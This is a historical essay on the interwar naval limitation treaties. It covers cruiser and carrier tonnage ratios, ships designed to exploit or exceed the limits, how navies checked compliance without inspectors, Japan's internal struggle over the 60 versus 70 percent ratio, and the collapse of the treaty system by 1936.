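The Americans could also trade each of their last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light ones. That odd figure makes sense because trading all three would give the United States 338,998 tons of cruisers, two tons less than Britain's 339,000. The negotiators had in effect agreed on an exchange rate of about a ton and a half of light cruiser for each ton of heavy cruiser, and nothing like it had existed at Geneva.

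The new totals were close to those the powers had failed to agree on in Washington. For cruisers and destroyers combined, the London figures were 473,500, 489,000 and 314,350 tons, 5 to 16 percent more than Hughes had proposed. By this measure, the years of unrestricted building had not led to a runaway race.

The London treaty cut planned cruisers more than existing ones. According to a report in Papers Past, A. V. Alexander, the head of the British Admiralty, told Parliament that month that the United States had come to the conference planning 23 heavy cruisers and would finish no more than 15 before 1936. Britain dropped three it had planned, and Japan would stay at the 12 it had. The 1937 count in Hansard matches the limits exactly, at 18 American ships, 15 British and 12 Japanese.

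The treaty set off a political crisis in Tokyo. France and Italy did not accept the new totals. Because such countries were not bound by them, the treaty included an escalator clause. If a country outside the agreement built ships that threatened one of the three powers, that power could raise its total after telling the others why, and they could raise theirs in proportion.

The treaty capped the number of heavy cruisers, but a light cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons. Navies responded by building very large cruisers with many smaller guns, such as the American *Brooklyn* class.

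### Ships designed around a definition

The 1922 treaty did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less toward a country's total, so in November 1929 Japan began building one, the *Ryujo*, planned at about 8,000 metric tons. The designers left out most of the armor to save weight and gave the ship a single hangar. During construction the navy decided it wanted 48 aircraft, twice as many as before, so the builders put a second hangar on top of the first. The ship was now tall, narrow and barely stable in rough seas.

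While the *Ryujo* was still under construction, the London treaty closed the loophole by counting any ship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement." Japan ended up with a bad ship that still counted toward its total, and it never completed another of the type.

The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan, Italy, France and Britain all designed ships to use the exemption. Japan's *Chidori*-class torpedo boats weighed 535 tons on paper and carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, the sort of armament found on a destroyer twice their size.

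A rolling ship rights itself because the water pushes up harder on its lower side. The higher the weight sits in the ship, the weaker this effect. Trials showed that the *Chidori* was unstable, and the builders added bulges to its hull until it passed. They then completed a sister ship, the *Tomozuru*, in February 1934. Less than three weeks later, on the night of March 12, it left Sasebo for a torpedo exercise, ran into a storm and capsized. About 100 of its crew of 113 died. It was carrying full ammunition but little of the fuel that would have helped to steady it.

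The Japanese navy then checked the stability of all its ships and found problems in carriers, cruisers, destroyers, minelayers and other types. It gave the *Tomozuru* and its sisters lighter guns and half as many torpedo tubes, and canceled sixteen more of the class. Foreigners had noticed the problem too. *Empire's Navy*, a 1935 article on Papers Past, says the *Tomozuru* had barely a third of a British destroyer's displacement but about the same weight of armament. Japan's efforts to keep its ships under a limit had led to deaths and years of repair work.

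The *Mogami* class was a more successful use of the rules. Japan had already reached its limit of twelve heavy cruisers, so it gave four new ships fifteen 6.1-inch guns each and counted them as light cruisers. The designers allowed for bigger guns from the start. In 1939 and 1940, when no treaty bound Japan any longer, the navy replaced each ship's five triple turrets with twin 8-inch turrets. Swapping turrets takes much less time than building a cruiser. But these ships were also top-heavy as built, and according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, fixing the faults in the *Mogami*s and other classes kept ships out of service for long periods.

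Japan did something similar with carriers. The 1930 treaty did not limit slow, lightly armed support ships. In 1933 Japan laid down the *Taigei*, a submarine tender (a floating supply base for submarines) designed for later conversion into a carrier. The navy took it out of service in December 1941, and by the end of November 1942 it was a light carrier with room for more than 30 aircraft. A rule in 1933 could have counted the *Taigei* as a carrier only by taking into account what Japan intended to do with it.

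The Americans had stretched the rules first. Their navy chose to finish two battlecruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, as carriers that would displace almost 36,000 tons each. This was nearly 3,000 tons over the special limit for conversions, which an American official, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., had proposed. The navy would not consider halving the engine power, which would have saved enough weight but made the ships about seven knots slower.

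Instead it relied on the 3,000-ton allowance for protection against aircraft and submarines. That clause, in the treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand, concerns the reconstruction of ships that a navy already had. The Americans read it as covering weight added during the original conversion, and went on listing both carriers at 33,000 tons with a note about the allowance. No other government challenged them. (American chip companies have since designed products to fit just inside export limits, though those limits come from one government and not from a treaty.)

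### Ships heavier than declared

In August 1936, soon after the Spanish Civil War began, an aviation fuel explosion damaged the bow of the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* off Spain. The ship went to the British base at Gibraltar for emergency repairs. According to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military history blog, dockyard workers and naval staff there could easily tell that it was much heavier and better armored than Italy had admitted. They told their superiors, but the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, never raised it with Rome. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* gives the true standard displacement as 11,683 tons, nearly 17 percent over the limit.

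Japan's *Myoko* class was overweight too. Global Maritime History's *The Royal Navy & the Far East in the 1930s* calls these cruisers the first that Japan designed to exceed the treaty limit, and says they ended up further over it than planned. The excess was therefore partly deliberate and partly due to poor weight control during construction, and outside observers could not have told the two apart.

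Navypedia puts the real displacement of the Japanese carrier *Ryujo* at about 10,000 tons, against the 8,000 that Japan declared. Once the London treaty counted small carriers, the undeclared 2,000 tons should have counted against Japan's carrier tonnage limit.

Naval Gazing argues that the limits were useful even when countries cheated, because a nominally 10,000-ton cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons was still a much less dangerous opponent than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. Even if all nineteen Italian and Japanese heavy cruisers had been 2,000 tons overweight, the excess would have totaled 38,000 tons, about as much as one large battleship. The extra weight would have mattered in a battle between cruisers, but it would not have changed the balance between whole navies.

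### How navies checked one another

The 1930 treaty, like the 1922 treaty, had no inspectors. Historians at the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency studied the negotiations and found no sign that anyone had considered an inspection body. The 1930 treaty extended the notification requirement to most smaller warships. Each power had to report a ship within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completion, giving the ship's type and its own figures for displacement, length, beam (width), draft (depth below the waterline) and largest gun.

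Navies checked compliance with the treaty limits using whatever intelligence they had, mainly from naval attachés, officers posted to embassies. The American naval intelligence office had prepared charts of comparative tonnage for the 1921 conference. According to CIMSEC, a website on maritime security, the office had more press clippings after the First World War than its staff could use.

An attaché could count a navy's ships but had to estimate their weight. If he knew a ship's length, beam and draft, he could calculate the weight of water that would fill a box of that size, then estimate how much of the box the hull took up. For the *Gorizia*, the water would weigh about 27,800 metric tons. The fully loaded ship weighed 14,530, or 52 percent of that. An observer who guessed 47 percent would have been wrong by almost 1,500 tons, nearly the whole amount by which the ship exceeded the treaty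 limit. He would also have had to guess how much fuel was on board, since the *Gorizia* weighed 2,660 metric tons more with full tanks and stores than at standard displacement.

British estimates of the Japanese fleet in 1941 show the same pattern. Weapons and Warfare reports that naval intelligence got most of the numbers about right, estimating 126 destroyers when there were 112 and 80 submarines when there were 65, but made more important mistakes about displacement and armament. Without inspectors, it was therefore fairly safe to limit the number of ships but not the size of each one. A secret battleship would have been hard to miss, but outsiders could not confidently detect an extra 1,000 or 2,000 tons on a ship.

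The lack of inspection also led to false suspicions. From the late 1920s, American officers feared that Japan was fortifying the Pacific islands it governed, which the Washington treaty forbade. Japan did not let naval observers visit. The officers had at first scorned inspection but gradually came to want it. Japanese records examined later did not confirm their fears.

The agency's historians doubted that inspectors would have made much difference. After the First World War, the victors sent inspectors into Germany to enforce the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles, yet the Germans broke those terms far more often than anyone broke the naval treaties. The historians thought this was because Versailles was imposed on Germany, while the naval powers had negotiated their limits. They also concluded that the signatories seemed to have honored the naval treaties, but the *Gorizia*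 and the *Myoko*s exceeded the treaty weight limit.

A government that found a violation did not always protest. Britain had good evidence from its own dockyard that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was over the tonnage limit, but it kept quiet. The limits had only four months left to run, so Britain had little to gain from a quarrel with Italy.

### Did the treaty create the carrier fleets?

The treaty helped carrier development by leaving the United States and Japan with large, fast, unfinished hulls to convert. The U.S. Navy's history calls the conversions a perhaps unintended consequence. American planners estimated that finishing a battlecruiser as a carrier would cost $22.4 million, compared with $27.1 million for a new carrier, but the two American conversions ended up costing about $45 million each. Japan converted the battlecruiser *Akagi* and the battleship *Kaga*.

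The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* joined the fleet in 1927, and their part in its annual exercises convinced the American navy that large carriers were worth having. Congress probably wouldn't have paid for two new 36,000-ton carriers in the 1920s if the hulls hadn't already existed.

The United States and Japan were already working on carriers before they signed the treaty. The first American carrier, a converted coal ship, entered service on March 20, 1922, six weeks after the signing and long before the treaty took effect. Japan's first carrier came out of a building program that Naval Aviation News, an American navy magazine, dates to 1920. The first American ship built as a carrier, the *Ranger*, entered service in 1934. The treaty also capped carriers as well as encouraging them, and the two big conversions used up almost half of the American allowance.

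Britain is the best evidence against giving the treaty too much credit. It had the same carrier allowance as the United States and more experience with naval aircraft than anyone in 1922, yet it fell behind both the Americans and the Japanese. *Naval Air Operation*, a paper published by a research institute of Japan's defense ministry, follows the historian Geoffrey Till in attributing much of this to Britain's strategic situation. The Americans and the Japanese were preparing for a war across the Pacific, where there were few airfields. The paper adds that disarmament also held Britain back. Since the three navies progressed at different rates under the same rules, something other than the rules must explain much of the difference.

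A carrier's strength depended more on its aircraft than on its hull. The designers of the *Lexington* did not trust aircraft to be enough, so they also gave it eight 8-inch guns. The *Ryujo* flew biplane fighters until 1938. Carriers became dangerous to battleships as aircraft engines, bombs and torpedoes improved, none of which the treaty limited.

Switching from battleship tonnage to carrier tonnage would not have given the negotiators a good measure. The three largest navies' carrier allowances were in the same ratio as their battleship allowances, so the ranking would have been the same. Tonnage was also a poor guide to how many planes a carrier could operate. The *Lexington*'s designers planned for 78 aircraft on 36,000 tons, or about two per thousand tons. The *Ryujo* could operate 37 on roughly 10,000 tons, or nearly four per thousand, though a typhoon in 1935 damaged its flight deck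 and flooded its hangar.

Battleship tonnage became a bad measure of naval strength mostly after the treaty's limits had expired. While the limits were in force, few carrier planes could have sunk a modern battleship that was under way and shooting back. Carriers first fought each other in the Battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942, more than five years after the limits expired.

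## Japan and the lower ratio, 1921 to 1934

Japan built overloaded cruisers and top-heavy torpedo boats partly to make up for being limited to 60 percent of American capital-ship strength. Its naval staff had wanted 70 percent and believed the difference could decide a war. According to Zimm, in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, the navy tried to close the gap by training its crews to extremes, designing ships to outmatch American ones of the same weight, and planning to wear down the American fleet before the main battle.

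### Why 70 percent

Two instructors at the Naval Staff College in Tokyo, Sato Tetsutaro and Akiyama Saneyuki, arrived at the figure by working out how strong Japan had to be to survive a war with the United States. *Influence of Alfred Thayer Mahan on Japanese Maritime Strategy* (Bose, 2020), following the naval historians David Evans and Mark Peattie, explains that the instructors started from a common belief of the time, that a fleet attacking another in its home waters needed 50 percent more firepower. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* credits the two men and a colleague, Suzuki Kantaro, with ideas that influenced the navy for nearly three decades.

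An American fleet of 10 units is 1.43 times as strong as a Japanese fleet of 7, just short of the margin it needs, and 1.67 times as strong as a fleet of 6, which is more than enough. The dividing line is a Japanese fleet two-thirds the size of the American one, which falls between the 60 and 70 percent ratios. Akiyama thought that 70 percent would give Japan an even chance, and Sato thought slightly better than even.

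American officers assumed that a fleet lost 10 percent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it operated from its main base, because of fouled hulls, poor maintenance, low morale and attacks on the way. An American fleet fighting in the western Pacific would therefore lose about 30 percent. At a ratio of 10:7 it would arrive equal to the Japanese fleet, and at 10:6 it would have an advantage of 7 to 6, or 16.7 percent. Zimm writes that the Americans considered even this barely adequate, and that their war games of a direct advance to the Philippines often ended in disaster.

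Bose attributes the distance rule to the Japanese, while Zimm calls it American. The distance rule and the 50 percent margin probably express the same allowance for distance, since a fleet that sets out with a 50 percent margin and loses 30 percent of its strength on the voyage arrives with a margin of only 5 percent. Applying both rules would therefore count the effect of distance twice.

Both navies had studied the American strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, and they made similar calculations. The historian Asada Sadao, drawing on Japanese naval records, describes the result in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*. In 1920 Tokyo obtained a confidential American war plan, from which its staff gathered that the United States wanted at least three-to-two superiority. A Japanese admiral later remarked that this was exactly why one side insisted on 60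 percent and the other on 70. The ratio that would make Japan feel safe would also convince American officers that they couldn't defend the Philippines.

### The square law

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of this kind of battle. Suppose that all the ships are equally good and that each can fire at any enemy ship. Each side then loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing. If A and B are the numbers of ships left and k is the rate at which one ship destroys enemies, then

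dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

Multiplying the first equation by A and the second by B makes the right-hand sides equal, so A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. If the larger fleet fights until it has destroyed the smaller one, it therefore finishes with √(A² − B²) ships.

Ten ships have √51, or about 7.1, left after destroying seven, and √64, or 8.0, left after destroying six. The weaker side loses strength faster and faster because each ship it loses leaves it with fewer guns to damage the enemy. In an example from NavWeaps, the stronger fleet sinks two enemy ships in 28 minutes and doesn't lose a ship until the 35th minute.

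| Japanese strength (American = 10) | Result with no loss for distance | Result if the Americans arrive with 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Americans win with 8.0 left | Americans win with 3.6 left |
| 7 | Americans win with 7.1 left | Both fleets destroyed |
| 10 | Both fleets destroyed | Japanese win with 7.1 left |

Without the distance rule, Japan loses at either ratio. The seventh unit raises the American loss from 2.0 units to 2.9, which might help to deter an attack, but 70 percent is not a threshold. With the distance rule, the seventh unit changes the result from a Japanese defeat to a draw.

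Under the square law, it was also hard to make up for numbers with quality, because a fleet's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of its ships but to the square of their number. To match ten American ships, seven Japanese ships would each have to be about twice as effective, and six would each have to be 2.8 times as effective. This also weakens the Japanese case for 70 percent. If all ten American ships arrived but fought at 70 percent of their usual effectiveness, they would still beat seven Japanese ships, with about 5.5 ships left.

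In its simple form, the square law assumes that fleets fight to the finish and bring every gun to bear, which real fleets rarely do. It also leaves out darkness, submarines, aircraft and the chance that a losing fleet will retreat. *Weight of Shell Must Tell*, by MacKay, Price and Wood, applies the law to the battle of Jutland but combines it with the fleets' positions and their commanders' decisions.

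Ships also differ in quality. The U.S. Naval War College rated each ship by multiplying its staying power by its hitting power, which depended on the range and the enemy's armor. The treaty treated the British and American fleets as equal by tonnage, but in the early 1920s Captain Joseph Reeves calculated that the British fleet had three to six times the fighting strength of the American one at 24,000 to 30,000 yards, since many American guns couldn't shoot that far.

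The model also covers only one battle and leaves out the building of ships to replace those lost. Japan's two leading naval figures at Washington disagreed mostly about what American shipbuilding capacity meant for Japan.

### The two Katos

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who accepted the 60 percent ratio, and Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji (no relation), his chief naval adviser at the conference, both reasoned from the fact that the United States was far richer than Japan.

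Kato Tomosaburo had designed Japan's capital-ship program, but in February 1919 he told a budget committee of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Japan was not up to competing with the United States. The First World War had convinced him that a navy was only as strong as the industry and trade behind it. He concluded that Japan should keep a peacetime fleet it could afford and avoid war with the United States through diplomacy, which he called the essence of national defense. A treaty that held Japan to 60 percent of American capital-ship tonnage would also limit the United States, which could otherwise build as much as it liked. He also thought that American bases in Guam and the Philippines mattered more than a few points of ratio.

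Kato Kanji argued that a rich country needed a smaller navy in peacetime because it could build a bigger one after war broke out. Japan couldn't, so it needed its strength at the start and had to win before American factories made a difference. He concluded that even equal limits would favor the United States, and that holding Japan to 60 percent of the American limit would put it at a greater disadvantage.

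This was a serious argument, but it didn't show how Japan could get what it needed. If the conference had failed, the Americans could have finished the ships they were building, and Japan would probably have ended up with less than 60 percent. Kato Tomosaburo's position also had a weakness. It protected Japan only while diplomacy worked, and it gave his officers no convincing plan for winning if diplomacy failed.

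Kato Kanji also objected on principle. He held that a sovereign country was entitled to equality, 10:10, and that 70 percent was therefore already Japan's maximum concession. He called the American plan an unequal treaty, a phrase that would have reminded any Japanese listener of the terms Western powers had imposed on the country in the 1850s. This objection did not depend on the staff college's calculations, and only parity could have satisfied it.

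At Washington, Kato Kanji cabled his dissent to the Naval General Staff, the body that planned operations, without the knowledge of his chief, Kato Tomosaburo. The cable changed nothing, because Kato Tomosaburo had already secured the support of the government and of Admiral Togo Heihachiro, the hero of Japan's 1905 victory over Russia. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, witnesses saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now." Not every historian accepts that the two men were so opposed. On another reading, Kato Kanji had pressed for 70 percent because his chief wanted him to, and he praised the treaty in public whatever he felt in private.

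### The Treaty Faction and the Fleet Faction

Kato Tomosaburo became prime minister in June 1922. He wanted to let civilians serve as navy minister and to put the Naval General Staff firmly under the minister's control. He had cancer and died in August 1923 with neither reform in place.

By then Kato Kanji was vice-chief of the Naval General Staff. In February 1923 the army and navy staffs had agreed on a new defense policy that named the United States as the main enemy of both services and called a clash inevitable "sooner or later." They consulted the dying prime minister only after they had settled it, and he reluctantly consented.

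The officers who defended the naval treaties became known as the Treaty Faction, and their opponents as the Fleet Faction. The Treaty Faction was strongest in the Navy Ministry, which dealt with budgets, politicians and foreign governments. The Fleet Faction was strongest in the Naval General Staff and at sea. The officers' careers help explain the split. Yamanashi Katsunoshin and Hori Teikichi, two leading members of the Treaty Faction, had held no important posts in the fleet, while Kato Kanji and his ally Suetsugu Nobumasa, of the Fleet Faction, had held none in the ministry.

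The treaty also hurt officers personally. The navy cut staff, and the class that entered the Naval Academy in 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. Those who stayed had to train harder. When Kato Kanji took command of the main fleet in December 1926, he ordered relentless night exercises to make up for Japan's lower ratio. Four cruisers collided on a moonless night in August 1927, with 120 casualties, and Kato told his commanders to hold more of these exercises.

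Suetsugu devised the plan to wear down the American fleet by attacking it with large, fast submarines as it crossed the Pacific. Zimm reports that when the Japanese navy tested this plan in exercises, it never found the American fleet quickly and precisely enough to concentrate the attacks. The exercises gave Japanese officers a practical reason to worry about the 60 percent ratio, whatever they felt about equality.

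The Treaty Faction also wanted 70 percent, at least for ships that the Washington treaty had left out. In 1928 a committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo, most of whose members favored limits, called the battleship ratio "on the whole advantageous" because it limited two stronger industrial powers. But the committee also insisted on 70 percent for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It reasoned that Japan had accepted 60 percent in battleships in return for the freeze on Pacific bases, and had received nothing similar for the smaller ships.

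The factions differed more over what to do when Japan couldn't get 70 percent. At Geneva in 1927, the Japanese delegates and a British admiral worked out a compromise that would have given Japan 65 percent in cruisers and destroyers. With equal submarine tonnage, Japan would have had 68.7 percent overall. The navy's vice-minister, Osumi Mineo, an ally of Kato Kanji, told the delegates to withdraw the compromise. One delegate later wrote that Osumi had rebuked him as though he were a traitor. An American admiral at the talks thought even 50 percent would practically give Japan parity in its home waters.

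### The crisis of 1930

Before the London conference, the Japanese cabinet approved three demands: 70 percent of American tonnage in the smaller ships overall, 70 percent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. Kato Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, campaigned publicly for them. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi wanted to save money and stay on good terms with Britain and the United States. He sent a civilian, the former prime minister Wakatsuki Reijiro, to lead the delegation. Wakatsuki thought 65 to 67 percent would be enough.

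In March 1930 the American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo reached a compromise. It limited Japan's heavy cruisers to 60 percent of the American total, but the United States would delay building its last three, which left Japan with about 72 percent until the treaty expired. Japan would have the same submarine tonnage as the Americans, though that was about two-thirds of what it wanted.

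By the final treaty's totals, Japan's share of all these ships was 69.75 percent. It missed its overall target by about 1,300 tons, roughly the weight of one small destroyer.

Kato Kanji called the deal a pie crust without the filling. His objection had some merit. Japan planned to use its submarines against American battleships, so it needed a certain number of them, and parity with the American submarine fleet was of little use. He also pointed out that Japan already had more than 80 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers. Under a 60 percent ratio, Japan's relative strength would therefore fall once the Americans built their ships.

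The delegation in London was close to open revolt. Wakatsuki sent telegrams through Matsudaira to keep them from the naval delegates, but the navy's codebreakers read them. The naval advisers cabled their own complaints to Tokyo. When an official from the finance ministry brought up the cost of an arms race, Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, threatened to hit him.

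Hamaguchi told naval leaders on March 25 that he would not let the conference fail, even if he lost his office or his life over it. Two days later Emperor Hirohito urged him to conclude the treaty quickly. The cabinet sent its acceptance, and the delegates signed on April 22.

According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, many people thought Kato Kanji had at one point accepted the compromise. He then tried to appeal to the emperor to block it, and the navy claimed the government had violated the emperor's right of supreme command.

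The constitution of 1889 made this claim possible. One article gave the emperor command of the army and navy, and the chiefs of staff advised him on it without going through the cabinet. The next article let him decide the size of the armed forces, which the government held was a matter for ministers because it depended on the budget. Hori, in the Navy Ministry, agreed. The Naval General Staff replied that nobody could plan a war without a say in the number of ships. The main opposition party, the Seiyukai, took up the General Staff's case in parliament as a good way to attack Hamaguchi.

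Time reported that Kato Kanji declined to attend a farewell dinner for the American ambassador, and that the navy minister's call on him after returning from London lasted only the five minutes etiquette required. In April the Wanganui Chronicle's *Japanese Navy* (1930) reported that Kato was resigning, but he kept his post until June 11. He then moved to the Supreme Military Council, which had to advise the emperor on ratification. In July the council let the treaty through but told the emperor that the navy opposed extending it beyond 1936.

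Japan ratified the treaty in October. On November 14 a young ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died of his wounds the following August. In May 1932 a group of naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, who had used the supreme command issue against Hamaguchi when he was leader of the Seiyukai. Three of the young officers involved came from Naval Academy classes affected by the cuts after the Washington treaty.

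### The purge and the common upper limit

Osumi became navy minister in January 1933. Over the next two years he forced leading supporters of the treaties, including Yamanashi and Hori, into early retirement. The Naval General Staff also gained control over decisions about fleet size, the reverse of what Kato Tomosaburo had wanted. Few of the remaining senior officers would argue in public for keeping the limits.

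In October 1934 Yamamoto went to London for talks about a new treaty. Japan no longer asked for 70 percent. It proposed a common upper limit, under which all the main naval powers would be allowed the same total tonnage and each could choose its own mix of ships. It also wanted to abolish or sharply reduce battleships, carriers and heavy cruisers, the ships that an American fleet would need to cross the Pacific.

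Japan's proposal was still a quantitative limit, but with a ratio of 1:1. Japanese officials argued that equal ceilings respected every country's right to security and did not oblige anyone to build up to them. The Americans and the British replied that they had more than one ocean to defend. By the American distance rule, a fleet with a strength of 10 would reach Japanese waters with a strength of 7 and face a Japanese fleet of 10. The talks made no progress, and Japan gave notice in December that it would leave the Washington treaty.

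### How much did the ratio cause?

Prime Minister Saito Makoto, himself an admiral, said in 1933 that the navy's troubles went back to Kato Kanji's hostility to what Kato Tomosaburo had done at Washington. Asada agrees, calling the 1921 settlement a Pyrrhic victory and tracing the opposition of the 1930s to it through the same people and arguments. He describes what came next as the "race to Pearl Harbor," quoting the title of Stephen Pelz's 1974 book on the failure of the second London conference.

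Japan resented the ratio, but a ratio of 70 percent might not have kept it in the treaty. Kato Kanji claimed a right to parity in 1921, and by the late 1920s he thought 70 percent was too little. In 1930 Japan came within one destroyer's tonnage of 70 percent overall, and the Fleet Faction was still furious. A higher ratio would probably have helped the Treaty Faction, whose members believed in 70 percent themselves and had trouble defending anything lower, but it would not have satisfied the men in charge by 1934.

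Japan also left when the actual balance was unusually good for it. Zimm estimates that by 1936 the American and Japanese fleets were close to 10:7 in overall tonnage, because the United States hadn't built all the ships it was allowed. But in 1934 Congress authorized construction up to the treaty limits, so Japanese planners could expect their position to get worse if they stayed. After they left, it worsened faster. On December 1, 1941, the United States had 82 surface warships under construction and Japan had 21, the kind of contest Kato Tomosaburo had wanted to avoid.

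The immigration law that Congress passed in 1924 probably deepened an existing Japanese grievance, but it seems unlikely to have been the main reason the navy turned against the treaties. The law barred almost all Japanese immigrants. Many Japanese took it as a national insult, and it supported Kato Kanji's claim that the Western powers would never treat Japan as an equal. But the defense policy of February 1923 had already listed racial prejudice among the causes of a future war. And in 1928 the Nomura committee wrote that relations with the United States had improved so much since the Washington conference that no remaining dispute was serious enough to cause a war.

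Manchuria mattered more, though mainly for its effect on the government. Japanese army officers seized the region in September 1931 without the cabinet's approval, and Japan announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. This helps to explain why civilian leaders stopped resisting the navy's demand to let the London treaty expire, but not where the demand came from, because the navy had already told the emperor in July 1930 that it didn't want the treaty renewed. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the Manchurian crisis, and tried to regain it from mid-1933. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* also cites the Great Depression, which hit Japan especially hard because it depended on imports.

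Budgets and rivalry with the army had shaped the 70 percent argument from the beginning. Around 1900 the navy minister sent Sato abroad to study and used his writings to argue for a larger share of military spending. In 1907 the navy named the United States as its hypothetical enemy, largely to set a standard that would justify more ships, and Asada calls the United States in this role a "budgetary enemy." By the 1920s many officers believed the threat was real, and they planned, trained and wrote policy accordingly. An admiral who asked for 70 percent in 1930 may well have been sincere, but his navy also stood to gain money and influence from the claim.

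Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that the navy acted rationally in opposing limits it thought endangered the country, since its job was to defend it. In his view, the government failed by letting the navy decide when it should have put diplomacy first. He blames a flaw in civil-military relations that dated from the early Meiji era, the period after 1868 when Japan built its modern state. The 1930 crisis supports his argument. American admirals also disliked the Washington ratios, but they could not claim a constitutional right to bypass the president.

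## The end of the limits, 1934 to 1938, and the dispute over what they achieved

Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the Washington treaty in 1936. Its ambassador in Washington explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan objected to ratios, had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and was acting alone only because they had declined. He added that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement." That year, Japanese designers began work on battleships about twice the treaty's size limit.

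The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, answered in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that any country was free not to renew a treaty. The limits would stay in force for two more years, leaving time to negotiate new ones.

### A ratio for Germany

Britain's next naval agreement was with Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German navy to six armored ships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, and had forbidden submarines. According to Naval Gazing, Germany was already building submarines in 1935 and had laid down the battleship *Gneisenau* before the two governments signed the agreement.

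On June 18, 1935, Britain agreed that Germany's fleet could reach 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's total naval tonnage. NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) calls this ratio permanent. Germany's submarine tonnage could reach 45 percent of the Commonwealth's, or equal it if Germany first gave notice and discussed the matter.

This ratio had no fixed total. If no treaty limited the British fleet, Germany's share would be 35 percent of whatever Britain had, so every 100,000 tons that Britain added would entitle Germany to another 35,000. Germany also started so far below its allowance that the ratio probably couldn't restrain it for several years.

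Britain hoped the Anglo-German Naval Agreement would prevent a naval race like the one before the First World War and preserve British naval supremacy. But before the end of June, according to German History in Documents and Images, Hitler had assured his navy's commander, Admiral Erich Raeder, that Germany would eventually bring the fleet to full strength and use it against Britain. Germany renounced the agreement in April 1939, accusing Britain of a policy of encirclement (WW2DB, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*).

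### The walkout

The five Washington powers met in London in December 1935. Britain and the United States did not try as hard as they had in 1930. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that President Franklin Roosevelt sent a senior diplomat and the navy's top admiral instead of the secretaries of state and the navy, and that the British prime minister stayed out of the talks.

Japan again proposed a common upper limit for all the main navies, with a small adjustment for countries with greater needs. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, replied on January 15, 1936, that this was still a ratio, but one that made every navy equal (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). He argued that a country's security also depended on its army, air force, fortifications, coastline and distance from its rivals, so countries could be equally secure only if their navies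 were unequal. He offered proportional cuts to all the navies.

Japan left the conference, and its spokesman blamed the "adamant opposition" of the other delegations (*Japan Withdraws*, Papers Past). Few people seemed alarmed, and the *Los Angeles Times* cheerfully wrote, "So now for a naval race!"

Other countries besides Japan had tired of the ratios. In his *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), Davis told a Senate committee that every naval power at the conference had refused to continue them except Britain and the United States, which had the largest allotments under the 5:5:3 ratio.

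### A treaty without totals

The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on March 25, 1936, to run until the end of 1942. It had no fleet totals and no ratios. The text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains only qualitative limits:

| Type of ship | Largest size (tons) | Largest gun (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 | 14, or 16 if any Washington power refused 14 |
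| Aircraft carrier | 23,000 | 6.1 |
| Cruiser, until 1943 | 8,000 | 6.1 |
| Submarine | 2,000 | 5.1 |

The treaty also banned new capital ships under 17,500 tons until 1943. Otherwise, a navy could have built an oversized cruiser and called it a small battleship.

The reporting rules became stricter as the limits loosened. The 1930 treaty had required a report within a month after a navy laid a keel. Under the new treaty, each government had to announce its building program every year. At least four months before laying a keel, it had to report the ship's displacement, dimensions, horsepower, speed, guns and approximate number of aircraft.

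Unlike the 1922 treaty, the 1936 treaty had several escalator clauses. If a country outside the treaty authorized or built a ship above the limits, a party could announce that it also needed to exceed them, and by how much. The parties then had to consult and try to keep the excess small. After three months, each could exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise. A party could also change its yearly program if circumstances affected its security, but another party's building within the limits did not count as grounds for doing so.

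Davis presented this flexibility as an advantage, since governments had rejected the older treaties for being too rigid. The negotiators seem to have had little hope that later treaties would follow this one. Article 29 provides that none of the treaty's provisions "shall constitute a precedent for any future treaty."

### Fourteen inches or sixteen

The Washington limits expired on December 31, 1936. Britain laid down its first two new battleships the next day.

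Those ships had 14-inch guns. Britain had proposed this caliber mainly to save money, but also because it doubted that anyone could design a balanced 35,000-ton ship with 16-inch guns and the speed navies now wanted. By early 1937 the United States, France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had also agreed to the caliber, according to the U.S. Department of State, although the Soviets could build two ships with bigger guns.

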